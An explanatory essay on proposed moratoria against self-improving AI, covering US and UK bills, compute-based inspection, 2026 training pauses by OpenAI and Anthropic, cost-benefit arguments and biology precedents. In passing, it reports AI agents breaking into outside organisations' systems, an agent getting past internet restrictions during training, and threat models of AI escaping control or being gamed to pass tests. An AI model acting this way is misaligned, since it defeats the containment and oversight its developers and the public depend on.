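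ControlAI's draft might also stop upgrades to ordinary chatbots, although Miotti writes that the campaign "is not about AI in general". A chatbot that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too, and the draft presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence wherever a company's work has materially improved one of the four dangerous skills. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company ignored the risk or took it unreasonably, but failure to take the official precautions would normally be enough to show this. Ministers would write those precautions later, so they would decide how much ordinary chatbot development could continue.

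The third case is an agent that runs AI experiments. A company tells it to make training cheaper, and it chooses and runs an experiment, then uses the result to choose the next one. This is close to what the doctors feared, but their moratorium might not cover it, because the agent is not clearly an AGI. The 2023 letter would not have covered it either if the agent ran on an existing model and trained only small ones. Amodei's waiting period would keep the newest model out of this work for two or three months.

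Both bills target this agent directly. Casar told reporters that the American bill is aimed at AI that builds better versions of itself without people, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The British draft would prohibit the agent's work unless a person had approved its aims and methods before each important stage, but it does not explain what counts as approval. Its definition of the dangerous skills rules out "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but it has no such wording for automated research. A company might therefore stay within the law even if its researcher approved hundreds of plans without reading them.

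### How inspectors could check

A halt to large training runs is easier to check than a halt to research, because large runs need a lot of equipment. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁵ operations would therefore take:

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days

A company could finish in about a month with 10,000 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 10,000 American homes. Newer chips are faster, so a company would need fewer, but it would still have to buy or rent thousands.

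Inspectors could start by counting chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, and Miotti thinks Western control over chips could help to verify an international ban. ControlAI's draft would make designated suppliers of computing power record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. Suppliers would also report their total capacity. If a supplier could account for only 80,000 of its 100,000 chips, inspectors would know to look for the other 20,000. The records would not include chips already smuggled abroad.

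Software could help to locate chips. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it could have signed. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be no more than about 1,000 km away by cable. This could show that a chip was not on another continent, but not what it was computing.

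Governments could also require companies to report large training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Such reports are useful only if someone can detect false ones. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors enter business premises, copy records and test AI systems. Inspectors could stop the company from watching or recording the tests, making it harder to train a model to pass them.

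Some violations, such as letting an AI agent choose a lab's experiments, would not show up in a chip register or electricity records, but the lab's researchers would know about them. Whistleblowers therefore matter more for a ban on automated research than for a limit on large runs. The draft would give them secure channels, protection from retaliation, and immunity if they had acted in good faith and tried to prevent the offence. Companies that took specified precautions and then reported an accidental breach could also get lenient treatment, because otherwise they would have a strong reason to hide it.

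### Why a computing threshold wears out

A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models each year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations to train in 2026 will take about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2027 and 10²⁴ in 2028. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but a run of 10²⁴ operations needs 1,000 H100s for a month. Far more companies and universities have that many chips, and the rule would start to cover large protein models.

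Training after the main run weakens the threshold further. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, well below the American limit. It then produced R1 by rewarding the model for correct answers, a method called reinforcement learning. In January 2025, R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek said this further training cost $294,000. A rule could count the operations from both stages, but DeepSeek's total would still have been below 10²⁵. When a company publishes a model for anyone to download, other people can also do this kind of training on their own chips.

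A threshold for single runs would also miss most research. A thousand experiments of 10²³ operations use as much computing in total as one run of 10²⁶, but each experiment is only a hundredth of the American limit. An agent could run all of them legally if the law restricted only the size of a run. This is a good reason to regulate automated research separately, as ControlAI's draft does, even though inspectors would find such research harder to detect.

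### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Both companies halted some work in 2026, mostly after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on its unreleased Astra model where that work did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

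In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools, a category it said it would define broadly. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Press Trust of India reported that an agent had triggered the pause by getting past internet restrictions during training on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so it alone would decide when that condition was met. A newsletter reported that OpenAI had rated a model called Astra 6.2 in November. If that is correct, at least some of the work had probably restarted by then.

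Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In November it announced a longer delay, to protect its next model better against theft and improve its alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, "by at least six weeks, from November to January". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the delay, which Anthropic had already mentioned to prospective investors in October.

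Anthropic also introduced a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt, but it is hard to separate from work on capabilities, since a method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably could also make it a better researcher.

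Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can check when training starts. Its author accepts that Anthropic did change something in the schedule, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. He adds that Anthropic released new models in September and November, so the delay had not interrupted its sales. Outside evaluators with full access could check the dates, and perhaps the 14-day rule, but they could not force Anthropic to follow either.

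OpenAI's September pause covered far more activity than Anthropic's delay, while Anthropic gave a clearer date for resuming. Neither company faced a legal penalty for starting again early. The pauses show that companies can choose to stop valuable work for weeks, but they provide much less evidence about a moratorium that lasts for years and binds unwilling companies.

### What the American and British governments decided

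Trump has refused to impose a halt. In September he told the UN General Assembly that his government would "only encourage superintelligence" and would not rein it in, according to Common Dreams. He seemed to mean AI in general, because he had just told officials to replace "artificial" with "super" in government documents. He also posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Vice-President JD Vance has sounded more worried. Miotti quotes him as telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

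The American government has relied on voluntary measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump signed an executive order in June setting up a process through which companies can choose to share models with the government before release.

Landes reported in November that the Senate and House versions of the Sanders and Casar bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were both still in committee. They will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has said that a pause and a ban are the party's top priority. The sponsors could reintroduce the bill in January but would probably need two-thirds of each chamber to override a Trump veto.

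The British government has not supported a ban either, though it is more willing to regulate. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill, but the government called it the wrong approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Ministers were exploring narrower measures against threats to national security, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help. The same article reports that the government had rejected a "kill switch" for AI emergencies. ControlAI's draft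 would give ministers a similar power to order a company to stop a dangerous activity for up to six months at a time.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and that AI improving itself without people had come much closer in recent months. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he said the government's AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the remedies he proposed: human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good, none of which is a halt. Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree to them in a "Manchester Compact" at its summit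 in November 2027.

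## Arguments for and against a moratorium

Amodei called a full halt infeasible and undesirable, which are separate objections. Governments might arrange a halt that does more harm than good, or fail to arrange one that would have saved many lives.

### The case for waiting

The case for halting self-improving AGI has four premises: the harm could be irreversible, safeguards lag behind the technology, a delay would let them catch up, and governments could bring about a delay.

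People usually make technology safer by learning from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators find the fault and airlines fix it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that people may get only one attempt with a superintelligent system, because if it escaped their control and had hostile goals, they would have no power left to correct the mistake. Solving alignment would be a failsafe, because an aligned system might still treat people well even if nobody controlled it.

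OpenAI's slowness to notice the July attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that safeguards lag. It is less clear that a delay would help. Researchers could use the time to build better monitoring, but some dangers may appear only in more capable systems, which nobody could study during a halt.

Companies are unlikely to pause on their own. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Lord Hunt argues that each company feels compelled to hurry because its competitors do. He notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. If several companies feel this way, a law that binds them all could bring about the joint pause that none of them can arrange alone.

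### When a small chance is enough

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests that the acceptable risk is at most that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million.

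Emergency departments investigate many people with chest pain who turn out to have indigestion, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Price thinks that, by the same logic, people who dismiss the danger from AI need stronger evidence than people who want it taken seriously.

The usual objection is known as Pascal's mugging. If a tiny chance of a huge loss must always count, an unarmed mugger could get anyone's wallet by threatening something terrible enough. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but they are also guesses, as Hinton admits. And Price's rule is mainly a guide to when society should investigate a risk. A moratorium is a more drastic step, closer to surgery than to the blood test an emergency doctor first orders for chest pain.

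### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle puts a similar idea into law. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version requires whoever creates a risk to prove that their activity is safe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues for applying this version to AI developers, because they hold most of the information, but acknowledges that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. Drug regulators already require such proof, but they can ask for trials in a few hundred patients, and no comparable small trial of superintelligence is possible.

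In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version of the principle as sensible but says the strong version gives no guidance, because it forbids inaction as well as action. A regulator who demands years of testing protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die while they wait for good ones. Sunstein asks whether strict or lenient testing is the precautionary policy. A halt on AI raises the same question if it delays a cure for cancer.

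*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, answers this kind of objection by reserving the principle for risks of global ruin, where an error spreads to everyone. A person who crosses the road at the wrong moment, by contrast, dies alone, and others may learn from the mistake. On this view, the harm of delaying new drugs does not offset the risk of human extinction, because humanity would survive the delay.

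*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* adds that Sunstein himself later supported an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potential disasters that nobody can assign a probability to. He also wanted regulators to choose the cheapest effective measure, which might be compulsory testing rather than a halt. And if AI could prevent ruin as well as cause it, for example by stopping an engineered pandemic, precaution would again count against both halting and continuing. Precaution is therefore a strong argument for doing something about AI, but choosing a halt over other measures requires comparing their costs and benefits.

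### Fifteen million lives against eight billion

About 62 million people died in 2024, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which reproduces United Nations figures. Our World in Data (2023) puts the world's population in 2025 at about 8.2 billion. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a quarter of all deaths, and round the deaths down to 60 million. The cost of a year's delay is then:

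0.25 × 60 million = 15 million lives

Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than:

15 million / 8.2 billion = 0.0018, or about 0.18 percentage points

Slow clinical trials would do little to reduce the harm from delaying cures. If a year's halt delays every later cure by a year, the world still loses a full year of benefits, only later.

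The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Cost of the delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents 5% of deaths; one year's delay | 3 million lives | 0.04 points |
| AI prevents 25% of deaths; one year's delay | 15 million lives | 0.18 points |
| AI prevents all deaths; one year's delay | 60 million lives | 0.73 points |
| AI prevents 25% of deaths; five years' delay | 75 million lives | 0.91 points |
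| 25% and one year, counting years of life | 225 million years | 0.07 points |
| 25% and one year, counting the next century's births | 15 million lives | 0.07 points |

In the row on years of life, the assumed average gain for a patient saved by AI is 15 years, and the assumed average loss from extinction is 40 years per person. The threshold falls because many people who die in any year are old. The last row adds about 13 billion people, the number who would be born in a century at the present rate of 132 million a year.

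Whether a year's delay could achieve such a reduction depends first on the size of the risk. If the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is right, the delay would have to remove almost half of the risk to save 0.18 percentage points, which seems unlikely. It would have to remove about 6% of the risk at the median AI expert's estimate of 3%, and less than 2% at Hinton's lower figure of 10%. People who care equally about patients and about extinction can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a delay.

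The calculation also assumes that delay lowers the risk. If careful companies stopped while careless ones continued, the risk could rise, and a halt would then cause deaths through both the delay and the added risk.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, says that even a 1% probability of catastrophe justifies actions that are "economically large and meaningful" (Stanford GSB, 2026). American regulators generally value a life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 per person. This supports spending heavily on safety, which governments could do without a moratorium.

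### Bostrom's operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive will die without it, he argues, and with it medicine might stop people from ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that people who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old would live about 1,400 more. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

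(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Both figures compare launching now with never launching, so they count against a permanent ban but have little bearing on a temporary halt.

His second model, in which safety research reduces the danger while people wait, is the one relevant to a halt. According to the table in the forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is about eight months if the risk begins at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. At a starting risk of 50% it is more than nine years, and at 5% the best choice is to launch at once. Very slow research also favours an early launch, because people would die waiting for little extra safety.

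However, Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting. He turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The average person has 40 years left because most people are young, and few of them will die soon. Using the real death rate of about 0.76% in his formula raises the best delay at a 20% risk from eight months to about 11 years, or nearer ten after allowing for the ageing of people now alive. At a 5% risk, the best choice under the formula is still to launch at once.

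Other objections concern whose lives count. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances and criticises him for counting only people alive today. Bostrom says he has left future generations for later work. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a forum post, responds to arguments like Haggstrom's by claiming that nobody can predict effects on the distant future well enough to justify devastating harm now. But the long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of most events, since it rules out every later birth.

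Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of people who die at launch. By his arithmetic, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average comes to 42 years. Hardly anyone would agree to this, which suggests that adding up years of life leaves out something important about killing people.

Bostrom thinks a short pause could be valuable if it came late. He expects safety work to progress fastest in the months after a general AI first exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. He summarises the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also thinks a premature pause could do harm, because people would decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed one.

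The July attack is a serious problem for Bostrom's plan to pause between building a system and releasing it, because the attack happened during a test and much of the hacking came from an unreleased prototype. If a dangerous system can break out while researchers are studying it, that pause comes too late. The plan would work much better if companies could reliably contain what they build, which OpenAI could not do in July.

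He also points out that the best launch date differs from person to person. An 80-year-old with heart failure has little to lose from a risky launch and may not live to see a later one, while a healthy child can wait decades. A doctor who supports a moratorium in effect asks some present patients to accept a risk for the benefit of others. Nobody has consulted these patients, though many might agree for their grandchildren's sake.

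### What AI has done for patients so far

The assumption that AI would prevent a quarter of deaths goes far beyond what researchers have shown. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved an AI-designed drug. One of the furthest along was rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule, then tested it on 71 patients for 12 weeks. Those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 ml more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. The result is promising, but only 18 patients took that dose, and the trial was too short to show whether the drug prevents deaths.

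In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. This was higher than the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, roughly the usual rate. Only ten of the drugs had finished phase 2, so the true rate for AI-discovered drugs could be considerably higher or lower. So far, AI seems to help chemists make safer molecules more than it helps biologists understand disease, although the biology is the reason most drugs fail.

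Evidence from hospitals and clinics is stronger. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomised more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. In Taiwan, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues tested a program that reads heart tracings and alerts doctors to patients at high risk of death. Among almost 16,000 patients, 3.6% of those whose doctors could receive alerts died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. If other hospitals get the same result, a fairly simple program could save many lives.

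General chatbots have a more mixed record. At 15 clinics in Nairobi, Robert Korom and colleagues gave some clinicians an assistant that ran on an OpenAI model and warned them of likely mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the rest, but their patients did not report feeling significantly better afterwards.

All of these systems already exist, and none of them improves itself. A halt on self-improving AGI would not affect them, so they are poor evidence that it would lead to more deaths. They do show that medicine can still gain a lot from ordinary AI during a halt, which reduces the harm of waiting.

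New discoveries would also meet only some of patients' needs. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year although cheap drugs usually cure it, and most people with high blood pressure do not have it under control, even though good pills have existed for decades. A superintelligence might help to run clinics and supply chains as well as discover drugs, but governments would still have to pay for nurses. *The AI Dilemma*, which extends a model by Jones, finds that the case for accepting a high risk from AI weakens if the economy can also grow without it. The same reasoning applies to health, which was improving in most countries long before chatbots existed.

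### Rivals, stored chips and exempt armies

The most common objection is that rivals would continue developing AI. If the United States stopped, China might not, and the first self-improving AI might come from a government that cared less about safety. Bostrom adds that work could continue in secret, and that states which signed an agreement might cheat or accuse one another of cheating. Hunt replies that an arms race also endangers the countries leading it, since no government gains from losing control of its own military systems. He cites Cold War arms agreements and the ban on chemical weapons to show that rivals can make deals.

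Hunt is right that they share an interest, but a shared interest did not produce a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva. A limited agreement looks more realistic. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were level when dangerous systems were near, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest computing centres were idle. A company with a lead could also stop alone until its competitors caught up. He estimates that such a lead is only a few months, so the pause would last about as long as Anthropic's six-week delay, or a little longer.

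Another worry is that computing power would accumulate during a halt. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year. If companies stop training for two years but keep buying chips, the first run afterwards can be 16 times as large as the last one before. If researchers also keep making algorithms three times as efficient each year, the effective jump is 16 × 9, or 144 times. Society would have to adapt in a few months to changes that would otherwise have come gradually over two years. In Bostrom's extreme case, the halt lasts until ordinary computers can run dangerous models, and inspectors cannot find them all.

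Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, though they would still need many to serve customers. Regulators could also raise the permitted size of training runs in steps after the halt. Stopping the construction of data centres, as Sanders proposed in March, would directly limit the build-up of chips. A ban on automated research would slow progress in algorithms, but chips would still accumulate. The objection is serious for a simple ban on large training runs, but weaker for a halt that also covers chips and research and ends gradually.

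Exemptions from a moratorium could do more damage than cheating. Governments often exempt national security from their own rules, and Bostrom warns that such an exemption would move AI from civilian companies into the military. Armies would put more effort into destructive uses, fewer outsiders could see what they were doing, and a leader with the only advanced AI might use it to seize power. This would also worsen the doctors' second threat, autonomous weapons. A national moratorium that exempts the country's own army may well be worse than none. An international ban without exemptions would avoid the problem, but inspectors would have to enter military computing centres, which few governments would allow.

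Bostrom also fears that enforcing a strict ban would require a system of control that could turn totalitarian. At present, inspectors could concentrate on large data centers, which is far less intrusive than watching people. But as dangerous systems came to need less computing power, inspectors would have to watch smaller groups and eventually individuals. This is a reason to prefer a halt of a few years to an indefinite one.

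### Who gains, and whether it would end

Philip Ball suspects that talk of catastrophe serves the AI companies, and Nature took a similar view in a 2023 editorial, which said that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investors and weakens the case for regulation. Price answers that the editors questioned people's motives without having the expertise to show that the danger was negligible. Motives matter more when a company helps to write the rules, and who benefits depends largely on the type of rule. Licences favour firms that can afford lawyers and long tests, while a cap on model capability works against the leading firms, because their rivals can keep improving until they reach it.

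A moratorium would matter most to doctors if it covered medical AI. The proposals would still allow most narrow tools, but the assistant in Nairobi ran on a general model. A halt on larger general models would let such clinics keep the present version, which already reduces errors, but deny them the next one. Bostrom's complaint that badly written rules produce paperwork and slow useful applications is more worrying in medicine, because hospitals buy cautiously and a vague law could deter them from buying even legal products. An explicit exemption for medical tools would help, but a company could abuse it by describing a general model as a medical one.

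The final objection is that a temporary halt could become permanent. Bostrom compares the decision to that of a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but at each moment would rather wait a little longer. A politician who ended the halt would be blamed for any disaster, but one who extended it would not be blamed for deaths that a cure might have prevented. Drug regulators face the same pressure, which is partly why Sunstein's patients wait. The doctors' condition of "effective regulation" would make this worse because they don't define it, so an opponent of AI could always say that the rules were not yet effective.

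Lawmakers could give a moratorium an end date and require a new vote to extend it. Companies might just wait for it to expire, but if they spent the time on safety and could show the results, the moratorium would have served its purpose. An end date would be a bad idea if the danger were as great as the moratorium's strongest supporters believe. For anyone less certain, it is a reasonable concession to win the support of people who want AI's benefits.

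### Three moratoria in biology

Biologists have halted their own research before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Berg had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a human gut bacterium, and other scientists feared that the bacteria would escape. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter rules for more dangerous experiments. Some experiments had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

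The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months and ended because scientists had found a safeguard they trusted. This supports the premise that a delay can give safety work time to catch up. But the research had hardly begun, few laboratories could do it, and no company had a product to protect. Public funders could also enforce the rules by withholding grants. The feared dangers did not appear, and American regulators soon relaxed the rules.

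The second halt was less complete. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at government laboratories, the American government stopped funding gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It stopped 21 projects but later let ten of them resume. In December 2017 it ended the halt and introduced a review panel for risky proposals. The halt never applied to research funded privately or by other countries. Scientists still argue about whether it covered certain experiments, including some on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan supported by American grants. The vague definition caused trouble even though virologists applied it, and the term "self-improving AGI" is at least as vague.

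Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that future generations can inherit. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use it to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets almost the same conditions. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. No one has credibly reported another such birth since. A survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited the practice by 2020.

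That restraint has held well, with one known violator in more than a decade. But a moratorium on self-improving AGI might have to work perfectly. The violator harmed his patients' trust and perhaps the health of three children, but the damage stopped there. If the doctors are right about the danger of AGI, one laboratory that ignored a halt could endanger everyone. The American ban also shows that a temporary rule can last. In 2015 Congress barred regulators from considering applications to edit embryos for pregnancy. The clause expires with each year's budget, and Congress has renewed it ever since.

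AI differs from all three cases in the money at stake. A biologist who waited lost a publication or a grant, while an AI company that waits risks losing customers and investors. AI companies also pay for their own research, so no funder can stop it by withholding grants. Armies want advanced AI, but they had little use for edited embryos. On the other hand, few companies can afford the largest training runs, and thousands of chips are easier to detect than work on an embryo. The biological cases make a halt of several months among a few companies look feasible, especially if the companies know what must happen before work resumes. They offer little support for a halt that lasts many years against the wishes of rich companies and rival states.

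### What a halt would leave untouched

A halt on self-improving AGI would do almost nothing about the other three threats the doctors describe, because those come from systems that already exist. Campaigns could still use today's persuasive chatbots, and the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia needed only a cheap minicomputer. Firms could keep using today's software instead of hiring junior staff, and many that have not yet done so could start.

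A moratorium could stop some of these threats from growing, for example by delaying machines that could do nearly all work. The broader American pause would also delay larger chatbots, which might be more persuasive or replace more workers. Even under that pause, companies would keep finding new uses for their existing models.

Other measures would address the threats more directly than a moratorium. A law against manipulation could require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with a machine, and let outside researchers test whether popular chatbots favour a party. Independent election officials and courts may matter more for health, if Bollyky and colleagues are right about the value of free and fair elections. Democracies can limit police use of facial recognition and restrict exports of the technology. Neither these measures nor a moratorium would help people whose own government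 is watching them.

The ICRC's proposed bans and limits suit weapons better than a moratorium does, because they would apply however simple the software was. An agreement to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons would address a danger that does not depend on AGI.

To help people who lose work, governments already have policies supported by some evidence, such as generous unemployment insurance, job-search training, and guaranteed jobs. These would also help people who lose work to a recession or a factory closure, so they would be worth having even if AI destroyed few jobs.

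Federspiel and colleagues did not expect a moratorium to address all four threats they described, and they also asked for regulation of existing AI. A government that adopted only the moratorium would act on the most uncertain threat and leave unaddressed the three that doctors can already measure.
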